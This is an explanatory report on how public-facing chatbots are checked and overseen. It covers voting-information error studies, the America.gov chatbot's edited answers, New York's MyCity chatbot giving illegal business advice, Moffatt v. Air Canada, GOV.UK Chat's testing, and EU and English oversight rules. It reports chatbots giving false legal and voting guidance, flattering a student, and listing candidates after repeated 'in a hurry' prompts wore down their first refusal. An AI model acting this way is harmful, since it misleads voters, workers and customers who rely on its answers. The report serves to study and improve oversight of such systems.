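ChatGPT alone received about 18 billion messages a week in 2025, according to the estimate in the first section. If each reply took 15 seconds to read, checking them all would take 75 million hours a week, the full-time work of nearly 1.9 million people. Companies and public bodies that run chatbots for the public therefore send out answers that no person has read. They depend on automatic checks, testing before launch, reading samples of conversations afterwards, and complaints from users.

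### Voting information before the US midterms

Questions about how to vote are a good test of these chatbots. The law determines the right answer, the rules differ between states and change often, and a voter who misses a deadline can't make up for it later.

Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises a report by the American public radio network NPR on a study of seven chatbots and AI search tools. NPR's report came out on 2 November 2026, the day before the midterm elections. The public affairs firm Dewey Square Group conducted the study for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG), using questions that real voters ask. In October, 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% of answers contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example into going to vote on the wrong day or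 skipping a required step.

The error rate depended more on the chatbot than on the question. Anthropic's Claude gave wrong or outdated information one time in three, Microsoft's Copilot one time in four and ChatGPT one time in ten. If all seven answered the same number of questions, the other four averaged about 7%. In one answer, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones, so a voter who relied on them could have registered too late.

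Anthropic objected that the researchers had collected part of the data through its API, the connection software developers use, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. IFPG said an internal comparison had found Claude's API and web answers similar. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers about elections.

NPR ran a smaller test, asking five chatbots whom to vote for in New York races. All five declined at first. After two or three prompts, often including the claim that the user was "in a hurry", all but Google's Gemini listed candidates for a liberal and a conservative voter. The researchers call these "leaky refusals". OpenAI replied that NPR was trying to get a particular response and that most voters don't use ChatGPT this way. Anthropic said requests for voting advice made up about 0.01% of American Claude conversations in one September week. Both points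 may be true, but a developer that tests only the first reply would not find out that the chatbot lists candidates after further prompts.

An earlier study, *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), describes its method in much more detail. In June 2026, researchers from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue asked six models 15 ordinary voter questions and five leading questions for each of ten states, in English and Spanish, which gave 2,400 answers. The researchers first wrote a full answer to each ordinary question from official sources. A language model then looked for possible faults in the models' answers, and seven analysts made the final judgements.

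| Answers to ordinary voter questions | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate and complete | 71% | 55% |
| Outdated or inaccurate | 12% | 18% |

Most of the remaining answers were correct but left out something a voter needed, such as a deadline. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, gave accurate and complete answers to 89% of the English questions. The models did better with the leading questions, rejecting false or misleading claims in 91% of their English answers.

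The 12% is close to IFPG's 13.9%, although the two studies covered different products and months. Both figures may be too high for the country as a whole or for people using the ordinary apps. De la Fuente and colleagues chose states partly because their rules had recently changed, and used developer connections for five of the six models. They asked each question only once, so the differences between models are rough estimates.

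In several errors, the models presented old rules as current. Minnesota changed its law in 2024 to let any adult US citizen witness an absentee ballot, but in June 2026 models still gave the old rule that the witness had to be a registered Minnesota voter or a notary. In Arizona, voters whose signature didn't match the one on file had five calendar days after the election to fix the problem, but every model except Gemini gave the older limit of five business days. For the November election, that would have put the deadline on Tuesday the 10th instead of Sunday the 8th. A second model checking the answer would probably have approved it, since most models made the same mistake.

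States United's *AI and Elections* reports factual errors in 6.9% of answers from Google's AI search and 8.2% from ChatGPT in autumn 2025, but in none of 402 answers in early 2026. At least 79 of the 402 were only lists of links, with no statements that could be wrong. That leaves at most 323 real answers. By the rule of thumb for clean records in the AMIE section, the true error rate could still be as high as about 0.9%, or higher if more of the answers were only links. The study also covered only three states and did not count omissions as errors. ChatGPT left out declared candidates in 88.9% of its answers about races for governor, and mentioned the state's official election website in only 39.4% of all its answers.

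Publishing a correction doesn't guarantee that chatbots will use it. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) asked several models about false claims circulating online and received misinformation both before and after it published its corrections. Direct contact with a developer can work better. AlgorithmWatch's *Large Language Models Continue To Be Unreliable Concerning Elections* reports that the organisation's research on German state elections in 2024 led to substantially more reliable safeguards in Copilot.

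### America.gov: when the operator changes the answers

In the voting studies, outsiders wanted the companies to change their chatbots' answers. But the concern with the US government's chatbot is that its operator may have had a political reason to change correct answers.

President Donald Trump launched America.gov on 29 September 2026 as a single place to ask about federal services. Its chatbot bases its answers on official government sources. *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies* (Legum, 2026) reports that Airbnb co-founder Joe Gebbia led the development, with help from Google's Gemini and SpaceXAI's Grok.

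Weissert (2026) reported in *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020* that, on launch day, the chatbot contradicted the president on the 2020 election, climate change and term limits. It said Joe Biden won in 2020, which matches the certified result. When CNN fact-checker Daniel Dale asked the White House for comment, it replied that the chatbot would be "updated", according to Raw Story's *White House says new AI chatbot will be 'updated'* (2026).

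Within hours, the chatbot stopped answering some political questions. Dale reported the next day that the administration appeared to have changed it so that it no longer corrected the president's false claims (Raw Story's *Trump chatbot reprogrammed to stop contradicting his lies* (2026)). Some users still got answers about the 2020 election and the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021, while others got refusals, according to *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020* (Lotz, 2026). The chatbot also still contradicted other claims by the president, according to *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (The Straits Times, 2026).

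The White House's promise of an update makes a deliberate change likely, but it is unclear who ordered it and what instructions they gave. Legum, a critic of the administration, calls it censorship, and the timing fits that reading. But a government can also have legitimate reasons to keep a service chatbot out of political disputes. A neutral rule would apply equally to questions that embarrass the president and those that embarrass his opponents. Outsiders could test this by asking matched pairs of questions and comparing how often the chatbot refuses each kind.

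An ordinary accuracy score would not reveal this kind of change, because refusals don't count as wrong answers. The score can stay the same or even rise when a chatbot starts refusing questions it used to answer correctly. Anyone overseeing a public chatbot therefore needs to know how often it refuses questions on each topic.

The people who can correct a chatbot can also suppress a true answer, so the operator should not be its only overseer. The operator could publish every change to the chatbot's instructions with a date and a reason, leaving out only details that would help attackers. An independent body could ask the chatbot the same few hundred questions each week and publish the replies. Journalists did this informally for America.gov on the first two days, when public interest was high, but they are less likely to notice a small change a year later.

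### MyCity: a chatbot that stayed online for two more years

New York City launched a chatbot for business owners in October 2023. It ran on Microsoft's AI service, and the city promised trusted information from more than 2,000 of its web pages. In March 2024, the news organisations The Markup and THE CITY asked it questions a small business might have. According to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024), the chatbot's answers included claims that employers could take a share of their workers' tips, that shops could refuse cash and that landlords could turn away tenants who paid with housing vouchers. All three are illegal in New York, with rare exceptions for landlords.

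*New York City's AI chatbot* (Offenhartz, 2024) reported that further questions produced more errors. The chatbot suggested that an employer could fire a worker for complaining about sexual harassment, and said a restaurant could serve cheese that a rat had bitten as long as it told its customers.

Simple testing before launch should have found some of these mistakes. The law against refusing cash dated from 2020, so outdated training data can't easily explain that error. City lawyers could have written a hundred questions with known answers in a few days and kept the chatbot offline until it passed.

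Mayor Eric Adams admitted that the chatbot was "wrong in some areas" but kept it online, arguing that users finding problems is a normal part of developing technology. Few business owners would spot a wrong answer about the law, so relying on users to find problems is less reasonable here than it is for a visible fault such as a broken button.

The city changed the warning on the chatbot's page within days. The new warning called the chatbot a "beta product" and told visitors to double-check its answers and not to use them as legal or professional advice. The chatbot answered yes when The Markup asked whether it could be used for professional business advice. The city later improved some answers and appeared to limit the questions the chatbot would take.

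The next mayor, Zohran Mamdani, announced in January 2026 that he would close the chatbot. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) quotes him calling it "functionally unusable" and putting its cost at about half a million dollars. It was gone by 4 February, 22 months after the first reports of its errors. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* concluded that the city had poorly managed the wider digital project that included the chatbot, on which it had spent $100 million.

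The new warnings could help only people who visited the page afterwards. Neither The Markup nor Offenhartz mentions any attempt to contact businesses that had already received illegal advice, and some of those businesses may still be following it.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada: who pays for a wrong answer

In a 2024 Canadian case, Jake Moffatt obtained compensation for wrong advice from the chatbot on Air Canada's website. Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022, and that day Moffatt asked the chatbot about bereavement fares, which are reduced prices for people travelling because a close relative has died. The chatbot answered that a customer who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in the answer linked to the airline's actual policy, which ruled out applications after the trip.

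Moffatt bought two flights between Vancouver and Toronto and applied for the refund on 17 November. The airline refused. On 5 February 2023, Moffatt sent the airline a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. Three days later, an employee admitted that the answer contained "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the issue so it could update the chatbot, but the airline still did not pay the refund.

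Christopher Rivers decided the case for British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. In his decision, Rivers (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, treated it as negligent misrepresentation, a careless false statement that causes a loss. Moffatt had to prove five things:

- Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care, which followed from their relationship as company and customer.
- The chatbot's statement was untrue or misleading.
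- The airline had been negligent. Rivers found that it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate.
- Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement. Rivers saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of a website was right and another wrong.
- Relying on it cost Moffatt money. Rivers accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at short notice at full price.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether on a fixed page or in a chatbot's answer.

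He ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, made up of $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in fees. The damages should have been $670.88, but the decision contains two $10 addition errors, both in the airline's favour. Even a formal document that a person has written and signed can contain errors that take only a minute to find.

The ruling is narrower than its fame suggests. The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions don't bind other courts. Air Canada referred to its contract terms but didn't submit them, so Rivers didn't have to decide whether such terms could protect a company. The airline also gave no information about how the chatbot worked, so the decision doesn't show whether a language model wrote the answer. The case doesn't settle whether a clear warning like New York's would have made Moffatt's reliance unreasonable.

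The reasoning is also harder to apply to the other chatbots in this section. Moffatt had paid the airline and lost the difference between two prices. A voter who misses a deadline after using a free chatbot has no obvious sum to claim. The voter also has no commercial relationship with the provider if the chatbot is on a government website, and perhaps only a weak one if a technology company runs it.

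### GOV.UK Chat: a service that publishes its results

The British government spent nearly three years developing GOV.UK Chat before releasing it widely. The chatbot answers questions about public services such as tax, benefits and visas, using only guidance on the government's website. The Government Digital Service (GDS) made the first prototype in July 2023 and ran two public pilots. GDS's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions on the web and another 641 asked 2,670 in the GOV.UK app.

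Its accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest test to 90% in the latest figure, published in March 2026. Subject experts and automated tools count an answer as accurate only if it meets all the standards for published guidance. Many of the other 10% of answers are correct but incomplete. This way of counting accuracy is much stricter than the one in the States United study, where incomplete answers counted as accurate.

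The GDS also publishes how often the chatbot gives an answer, which is 88% for questions within its scope. If the 90% applies to those answers, then

accurate answers = 0.88 × 0.90 ≈ 79% of questions in scope,

while about 9% get an answer that falls short and 12% get none. A user who gets no answer can at least look elsewhere.

The service held back its wider release until this testing was done. LITRG, a British group that gives tax guidance to people on low incomes, mentions a soft launch in March 2026. The service opened to all users of the GOV.UK app on 14 May. *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* (Trendall, 2026) reports that the app then had 563,000 registered users, who could opt in to the chatbot.

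Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes three kinds of checking:

- Automated tests compare each new version with questions whose correct answers the team already knows.
- Experts from several departments read conversation logs, and specialists try to provoke harmful answers. The web pilot included a manual review of 1,084 questions and answers.
- Software monitors the live service and flags possible safety or quality problems for people to review.

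Two guardrails also check the user's question and the finished answer. In the pilots, they stopped all 508 attempts to trick the chatbot into an inappropriate reply. Users wait an average of 10.7 seconds for an answer, which is a noticeable delay. They liked a version that streamed its answers, but the team would have to redesign some of the guardrails before using it.

The GDS does not write special fixes for single questions, because the chatbot covers hundreds of thousands of pages and every improvement has to work across all of them. This is sensible, but a person who reports a wrong answer may wait a long time for the next version to correct it. For a dangerous error, the team could temporarily block the answer and send users to the official page.

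The accuracy figures come from the GDS, which runs the chatbot, and date from before the wider release. The GDS could publish more useful figures by updating them every few months. It could also report tax, benefits and visas separately, since an average of 90% could hide a topic where a third of the answers are inaccurate.

### Finding errors sooner and telling the people affected

| Case | Who found the problem | How long it stood | Were the people affected told? |
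|---|---|---|---|
| Voting information, 2026 | Outside researchers | In some answers, since a rule changed in 2024 or 2025 | No sign of it |
| America.gov | Journalists questioned the first answers and the later refusals | Answers changed within hours, unevenly | Unclear |
| MyCity | Journalists | Up to five months before the first report, and some errors longer | Only new visitors saw the warnings |
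| Air Canada | The customer | At least 89 days | Moffatt, after complaining |
| GOV.UK Chat | Staff, outside experts and monitoring software | Not published | The GDS's accounts of its testing describe no procedure |

Testing before launch is the cheapest way to prevent these errors, and the operator knows best which questions to ask. A list of laws and deadlines that changed in the past three years would have covered the Minnesota and Arizona mistakes. Operators should test each rule with several questions, some direct and some broader. When de la Fuente and colleagues asked directly about the four-digit identification field on Utah's postal ballots, 10 of 12 answers explained that a ballot without the digits could still count. Only 4 of 36 answers to three broader questions about postal voting did.

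Testers should also ask each question more than once, because a chatbot's answers can vary. If one reply in five contains a particular error, a tester who asks once has a 20% chance of finding it, and one who asks ten times has an 89% chance.

Sampling answers after launch can show faults that the tests missed. Suppose a public chatbot gives 100,000 answers a month and 10% of them are poor. Staff who read a random 1,000 answers, at two minutes each, would need about 33 hours and find around 100 of the 10,000 poor ones. That is enough to identify the common faults and fix them for later users, but the staff would not see the other 9,900 poor answers.

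People mostly report errors that have visible consequences. Moffatt discovered the chatbot's mistake only because the airline refused the refund. A shop owner in New York who kept the staff's tips might not have learned of the mistake until a worker took legal action. A button for reporting errors is still worth having, as long as someone reads the reports and can act on them within a day. De la Fuente and colleagues recommend that election officials also test popular chatbots regularly and report errors to the developers.

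Once the operator confirms an error, it should look for everyone who received the wrong answer. This is easier if the service stores each answer with the passages it drew on and the version of the chatbot that wrote it. Staff could then search for all answers that made the same false claim. When a rule changes, they could use the same records to find people who had recently received the old version.

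Signed-in users could receive a short message in the app that quotes the wrong statement, corrects it and explains what to do next. GOV.UK Chat already requires a login, so it could do this if it kept conversations linked to accounts for long enough. Keeping that link creates a privacy risk, because the logs can contain details about debts, illness or immigration. Limiting it to a fixed period, such as three months, would reduce the risk and still cover many deadlines.

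To reach anonymous users, the operator can post a dated list of serious errors on the chatbot's page and show a correction to anyone who returns. Few people would read the list, so the operator should also publicly announce any error that could make someone lose a vote, a benefit or a job. New York could have published the three answers that wrongly allowed illegal conduct involving tips, cash and housing vouchers, with the correct rules beside them, and sent the list to business associations the same week.

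## Laws and official standards: the EU AI Act and England's rules for schools

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires human oversight of the AI systems it classes as high-risk. For schools, that duty starts only in December 2027, and it will probably not cover most AI tutors. England has no equivalent law. Its Department for Education publishes standards for AI products in schools, which are only guidance but cover what should happen during a conversation in much more detail than the Act does.

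### What Article 14 lets a supervisor do

The Act distinguishes between the provider, which offers an AI system under its own name, and the deployer, the organisation that uses it. With an AI tutor, the provider is usually a software company and the deployer is the school.

Article 14 covers the design of high-risk systems, which is the provider's job. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the text as amended to 27 July 2026. People must be able to oversee the system effectively during the period in which it is in use. The provider must enable them, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

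- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour,
- remain aware of automation bias,
- interpret the system's output correctly,
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output, and
- intervene, or halt the system in a safe state with a "stop" button or something similar.

These powers suit a system that recommends a decision, such as whether to admit a student, because the supervisor can reject the recommendation before anyone acts on it. In a chat, a wrong answer can mislead the user as soon as it appears. Eedi's tutors could override LearnLM's drafts because the platform held them back, but the teacher in the Scratch lessons could only correct what a child had already heard.

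A stop control is useful in both arrangements, and ClassAid's silent mode is a simple example. A "safe state" needs more thought if the pupil is in distress. The pupil should see a message that a teacher is coming, rather than have the chat suddenly stop.

Article 14 does not require a person to check every answer. The period in which a system is in use could mean the months in which a school runs a tutor, not the minutes of one conversation. The article requires people to confirm a result before the deployer acts on it only for remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, for example by their faces. Two competent people must confirm each match separately, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. For other systems, a school could argue that it is enough to have a working stop control and read samples of the answers regularly.

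The clause on automation bias is weak because it requires only awareness. Even 20 hours of training did not stop many physicians in the Pakistani trial from following wrong advice. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) also criticises how the Act divides responsibility. The awareness duty falls on the provider, but the bias depends partly on working conditions that the deployer controls. For example, a software company can warn about overreliance in its manual, but the tutoring service decides how many chats each tutor has open at once. The paper argues that the technical standards accompanying the Act should draw on current research into how people work with AI, and that both providers and deployers should be accountable.

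### What the school or clinic must do

The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out what an organisation must do when it uses a high-risk system as a deployer. It must assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority" and give them the support they need. It must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay.

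The duty to suspend is stronger than any rule that applied to New York's MyCity chatbot, which the mayor kept online after journalists showed that it gave illegal advice. The logs could also help staff find the people who received a wrong answer, although Article 26 does not require the organisation to contact them.

The article sets no limit on how many conversations one person may supervise and no minimum time for a check. It leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. "Necessary support" could reasonably include enough time to read, but until a regulator or court says so, an organisation could claim that giving a trained tutor 11 seconds per draft meets the requirement.

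Some organisations have hardly started to prepare. The privacy association IAPP reports in *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* that teams point to an organisational chart as proof of human oversight. More useful evidence would include each supervisor's training, the number of chats they handle at once and the times they stopped the system.

### Three school systems under the Act

Annex III of the Act lists the uses that count as high-risk. The text on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III* page has four entries for education:

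- deciding who gets into an institution, or assigning people to one,
- evaluating learning outcomes, "including when those outcomes are used to steer the learning process",
- assessing what level of education a person will receive or can access, and
- monitoring students for prohibited behaviour during tests.

The Commission published draft guidelines on this list on 19 May 2026 and planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year, according to EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high risk guidelines* (2026). Such guidelines are not binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation, as the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) acknowledges.

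Whether a system is high-risk depends on its provider's intended purpose. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a provider cannot take a system out of the high-risk class simply by requiring a human supervisor. It can claim an exemption if the system does only a minor task, such as sorting application files, but not if the system profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about them.

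A tutor that only answers pupils' questions does not fall under any of the four entries. The draft guidelines exclude tutoring systems that give personalised feedback and guidance. They also exclude tools that students choose for themselves, unless these lead to a recognised certificate. The classification does not depend on how often the tutor is wrong, so a school could use even the error-prone Scratch tutor without any duty under Article 14.

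A tutor that sets a quiz at the end of each unit and uses the result to choose the next unit is harder to classify. It seems to fit the wording of Annex III exactly, since it evaluates what a pupil has learned and uses the result to steer their learning. But the draft guidelines limit the entry to summative assessment, which contributes to a grade, a qualification or a similar decision about a pupil's path. They exclude formative assessment, which only helps the pupil improve, and give adaptive systems that adjust the difficulty of the material as an example.

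The guidelines are not entirely consistent on this point, because they also list choosing a pupil's next module among the purposes of evaluating learning outcomes. The AI Accountability Lab had asked the Commission to clarify undefined terms and uncertain scope in this part of Annex III in its *AIAL Feedback to European Commission's AI Act High-Risk Targeted Consultation* (2025). The Commission's narrow reading spares ordinary homework tools burdensome duties, but it makes the phrase about steering almost meaningless, and a court might give that phrase more weight.

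The same tutor clearly becomes high-risk if the provider intends teachers to use its unit reports for end-of-term grades or for placing pupils in the beginner or advanced class. If a school uses the reports this way against the provider's intentions, Article 25 of the Act can make the school responsible as a provider. Schools should therefore check a tutor's intended use before they copy its scores into a gradebook.

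The EU AI Act classes software that monitors exams as high-risk. The examples on the European Commission's *Education and vocational training* page include systems that use facial recognition, keystrokes and screen monitoring to detect cheating. A plagiarism check on homework is outside this category because it does not monitor a test. The Commission would also exempt a system that a human invigilator uses only to confirm an existing suspicion.

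The power to override the software matters a great deal here. Suppose 10 of 1,000 candidates cheat. Software that catches nine of them but also flags 5% of the honest candidates will accuse about 50 innocent people. An invigilator needs time to look at each case before anyone interrupts a candidate or cancels a result.

The Act also bans AI that infers people's emotions in educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. This could make it illegal for a voice tutor in an EU school to change its pace when it detects frustration in a pupil's voice. A developer might want that feature because pacing was the most common reason Eedi's tutors edited a draft.

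### When the duties start, and what already covers chatbots

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them and came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*.

The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, last updated in October 2026, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date when rules start to apply to the uses in Annex III, including education. Rules for AI in regulated products follow on 2 August 2028. The dates were delayed partly because Europe's standards bodies missed their deadlines for the technical standards companies would use to show compliance. By October 2026, they had published only one, on quality management. Until December 2027, schools have no duties under Articles 14 and 26, even for exam monitoring. The ban on emotion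 recognition has applied since February 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* overview.

Providers of ordinary chatbots have a different duty. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 has required them to make sure that people know they are talking to an AI system, unless this is obvious. According to the European Commission's page *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, the notice must come at the start of the first interaction, and providers should interpret the exception narrowly. National authorities can fine companies up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

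The duty applies when the AI communicates with the person directly, not through a human intermediary. Eedi's trial took place in Britain, outside the EU. If a company used the same design in France, it could argue that the person approving each message was the intermediary, even if the AI posed as "Claire the tutor". If the tutors instead intervened only after an alert, as Eedi plans, the pupils would be talking to the AI directly and the company would have to tell them so.

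A chatbot like New York's could comply with the disclosure requirement by introducing itself as AI and still give wrong answers, such as telling employers that they may take their workers' tips.

Article 50 also requires organisations to label AI-written text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. They can omit the label only if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and someone also holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. For this exemption, the European Commission defines review as a deliberate examination of the content by someone with relevant knowledge, and a spell check is not enough. The definition does not apply to private chats, but regulators could borrow it for Article 14. Eedi's qualified teachers would meet this standard when they had time to read a draft properly, but probably not when they were busiest.

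### England's standards for AI in schools

England's Department for Education first published its *Generative AI* standards in January 2025 and updated them on 19 January 2026. They are mainly for companies that sell AI products to schools and colleges, but schools can also use them as a checklist when buying a product. Some of the standards overlap with legal duties, for example on data protection.

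The update added standards on manipulation and on pupils' mental health and cognitive, emotional and social development. When announcing it, Education Secretary Bridget Phillipson cited cases that had raised fears of a link between unregulated chatbots and self-harm, and said the standards would direct pupils to human support when they needed it (Education Business' *DfE updates AI safety expectations for schools* (2026)).

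Many of the standards apply during a conversation, but others concern preparation or later review:

| Stage | What the Department for Education expects |
|---|---|
| Before use | A risk assessment, tests with a realistic range of users and new tests for every new version or model |
| During the conversation | Filtering of harmful content, an immediate explanation to the pupil when the product blocks something, alerts to staff, hints before solutions, time limits and support for a pupil in distress |
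| Afterwards | Logs of questions and answers, reports for teachers, a complaints process and continued study of the effects on pupils' development |

Filtering must work throughout the conversation and take account of its context, the pupil's age and any special educational needs. It must also handle other languages, images and misspellings. A filter that ignored context could block advice on preventing an overdose.

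The product must alert staff when a pupil seeks or reaches harmful content, or writes something that suggests a safeguarding problem. High-risk alerts go to the school's safeguarding lead "within an agreed timescale". The Department does not set that timescale, so the school must agree it with the supplier. The school should also decide what happens to alerts outside school hours, because the standards list a sudden increase in use at night as a possible sign of distress, and the safeguarding lead may well be asleep then.

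To protect pupils' thinking, products should by default start with hints, ask the pupil to attempt a step and show a full solution only after a genuine attempt. They should also report to teachers how often pupils ask the AI to do the work for them, as ClassAid's dashboard did. The exam results in the Turkish experiment support this approach.

Under the standards on emotional development, developers should not make an AI seem like a person. Products should avoid human names and phrases such as "I think", except in short role plays with a clear teaching purpose. "Claire the tutor" would not meet these standards, which were published after the first Eedi trial. Products should also avoid "persistent questioning" that prolongs a session without a clear teaching purpose. Eedi's tutors often removed questions of this kind from LearnLM's drafts.

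Accuracy is the main gap. The standards set no maximum error rate and require no alert when the AI may have said something false. An AI tutor could teach a child wrong arithmetic without triggering any of the required alerts.

A few standards address the problem indirectly. Products should "consistently perform as intended", and suppliers need evidence that their products achieve their stated purpose. Products should not flatter pupils or show unjustified confidence, which would rule out replies like SmartTest's "You're absolutely correct!" to a student who had typed "yay". The Department could close much of the gap by asking suppliers to publish error rates by subject and age group. These rates would need to come from real conversations, because the Scratch tutor did much worse with real children than in a quiet test.

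### The plan for AI tutors for disadvantaged pupils

Accuracy will matter more if the government's AI tutoring plan succeeds. Chantler-Hicks (2026), in *DfE’s AI tutoring plan prompt calls for more research*, reports that ministers planned to start trials of AI tutoring tools in secondary schools in 2026 and make the tools available to schools by the end of 2027. The tools could support up to 450,000 pupils a year on free school meals in years 9 to 11.

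The Department wants teachers to help companies design the tools and promises training for school staff. It also says the tools will complement face-to-face teaching, not replace it. These statements leave open whether a teacher or tutor would supervise the conversations, read reports afterwards or only decide which pupils use the tools.

The people quoted in Schools Week welcomed the aim but wanted better evidence. The Department cited research by the Education Endowment Foundation (EEF), a charity that studies what works in schools, in which one-to-one tuition sped up learning by about five months on average. But adults gave that tuition. Becky Francis, who leads the EEF, said the evidence on AI tutoring was "in its infancy" and wanted schools to monitor the tools carefully. Cat Scutt of the Chartered College of Teaching expected the tools to work better if teachers helped to create them.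 Susannah Hardyman of the charity Impetus saw potential in AI working alongside human tutors who can keep a pupil engaged and build trust.

Eedi's figures give a rough idea of what full supervision would cost. The EEF found the best results from half-hour sessions three to five times a week for up to ten weeks. At three sessions a week for ten weeks, each pupil would receive 15 hours. If one tutor supervised 3.5 chats at once, then

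supervision hours = 450,000 × 15 ÷ 3.5 ≈ 1.93 million a year.

At about £35 an hour, the rate implied by Eedi's cost estimates, this supervision would cost £68 million, or £150 per pupil. The true cost would be higher, because 3.5 was the point at which tutors could no longer cope. The government would also need more than 1,900 human tutors, each working 1,000 hours a year. Full supervision would be expensive but not absurd, and the trials could test whether it is worth the money by giving some pupils a supervised AI tutor and others the same AI tutor without supervision.

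### American laws that require a human

Some American states have laws that require a qualified person for certain services. Illinois's *Public Act 104-0201* bars community colleges from using AI as the "sole source of instruction" for a course in place of a faculty member. The governor signed it on 15 August 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Every course must have a teacher who meets the state's qualification rules, and that teacher may use AI to support the course.

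The law covers only public community colleges, not schools, universities or tutoring companies. It does not require the teacher to check what the AI tells students. An earlier draft, the Illinois General Assembly's *HB1859*, did not contain the words "sole source" and barred using AI in place of the main instructor. Under the final wording, a college might argue that a course is legal if AI does most of the teaching and a qualified person does the rest.

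State senator Mike Porfirio defended the law as protection for teachers' jobs and students' education, while state representative Paul Jacobs opposed it as too vague to work, according to the Washington Examiner's *Banning AI instruction in college could stifle innovation, IL lawmaker says*.

A second Illinois law, the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, took effect in August 2025 and is much stricter. Only licensed professionals may offer therapy, and they may not let AI conduct therapeutic conversations with clients. If AI drafts a treatment plan, the professional must review and approve it before using it. The ban on AI conversations applies even if a professional watches them live, so a therapy service in Illinois could probably not copy the Therabot trial, in which staff monitored a chatbot's messages to patients.

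Nevada passed a law in 2025 that bars public schools from using AI to do the mental health work of counsellors, psychologists and social workers. It also bars companies from claiming that their AI can provide professional mental health care. Neither ban stops a distressed pupil from asking a general chatbot for advice at home.

### Whether a human overseer only takes the blame

Critics fear that oversight rules protect organisations better than users. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system they had little control over fails. Just as the front of a car crumples to protect the driver, the human operator takes the blame and so protects the system and its owners. Johannes Walter of the German research institute ZEW, quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, warns that too many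 people treat oversight as a "panacea" and stop worrying about the AI once someone is watching it.

A busy tutor on a service like Eedi's could end up in this position. The company saves money by giving each tutor more chats, but if a false explanation then reaches a pupil, the record shows that a named tutor approved it.

The Act offers some protection against this, because Article 26 places its duties on the organisation, not the individual supervisor. If a school gives the job to someone without the authority to stop the system, the school is the one breaking the rule. But Article 26 does not settle whom an employer may discipline or whom an injured patient may sue. A physician who signs a message may also have to answer to a licensing body, whatever the clinic's workload.

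*Better together*, a 2025 analysis of the EU AI Act, identifies three reasons that scholars give for human oversight. Oversight can reduce bias and error, it makes people accountable where an AI system has no legal liability, and it brings empathy and attention to individual circumstances. The analysis concludes that the Act only partly puts these aims into practice.

The evidence that human supervision reduces errors is mixed, since supervisors miss errors and sometimes make good answers worse. There is better evidence that supervisors attend to the individual. Eedi's tutors changed LearnLM's drafts mostly to suit a particular pupil's patience or understanding, and one of the Boston physicians told a patient when to seek emergency care.

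A company can be held accountable for its chatbot's mistakes, rather than the person watching the chat. In the Air Canada case, the tribunal held the airline responsible for its chatbot's answer without asking which employee should have caught it. For most mistakes, this is fairer than blaming the person watching, because the company chooses the system, the workload and the safeguards.

Someone must still be able to act when a fault becomes known. A teacher who hears the AI repeat the same false rule to several pupils needs to switch it off at once, without contacting the supplier first. The critics are right that a supervisor's name on a form does not make the AI's answers safe, but without a supervisor, nobody in the room could stop it.

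Supervisors should therefore be held responsible only for what they have the time and power to act on. A tutoring company could set a maximum number of chats in each tutor's contract, let tutors pause new chats without penalty, and name the manager who sets the workload. It could also plant errors to measure how many tutors catch at that workload. If they catch only 40%, the company knows that most errors will reach pupils, and it would be unreasonable to blame one tutor for missing a real one.
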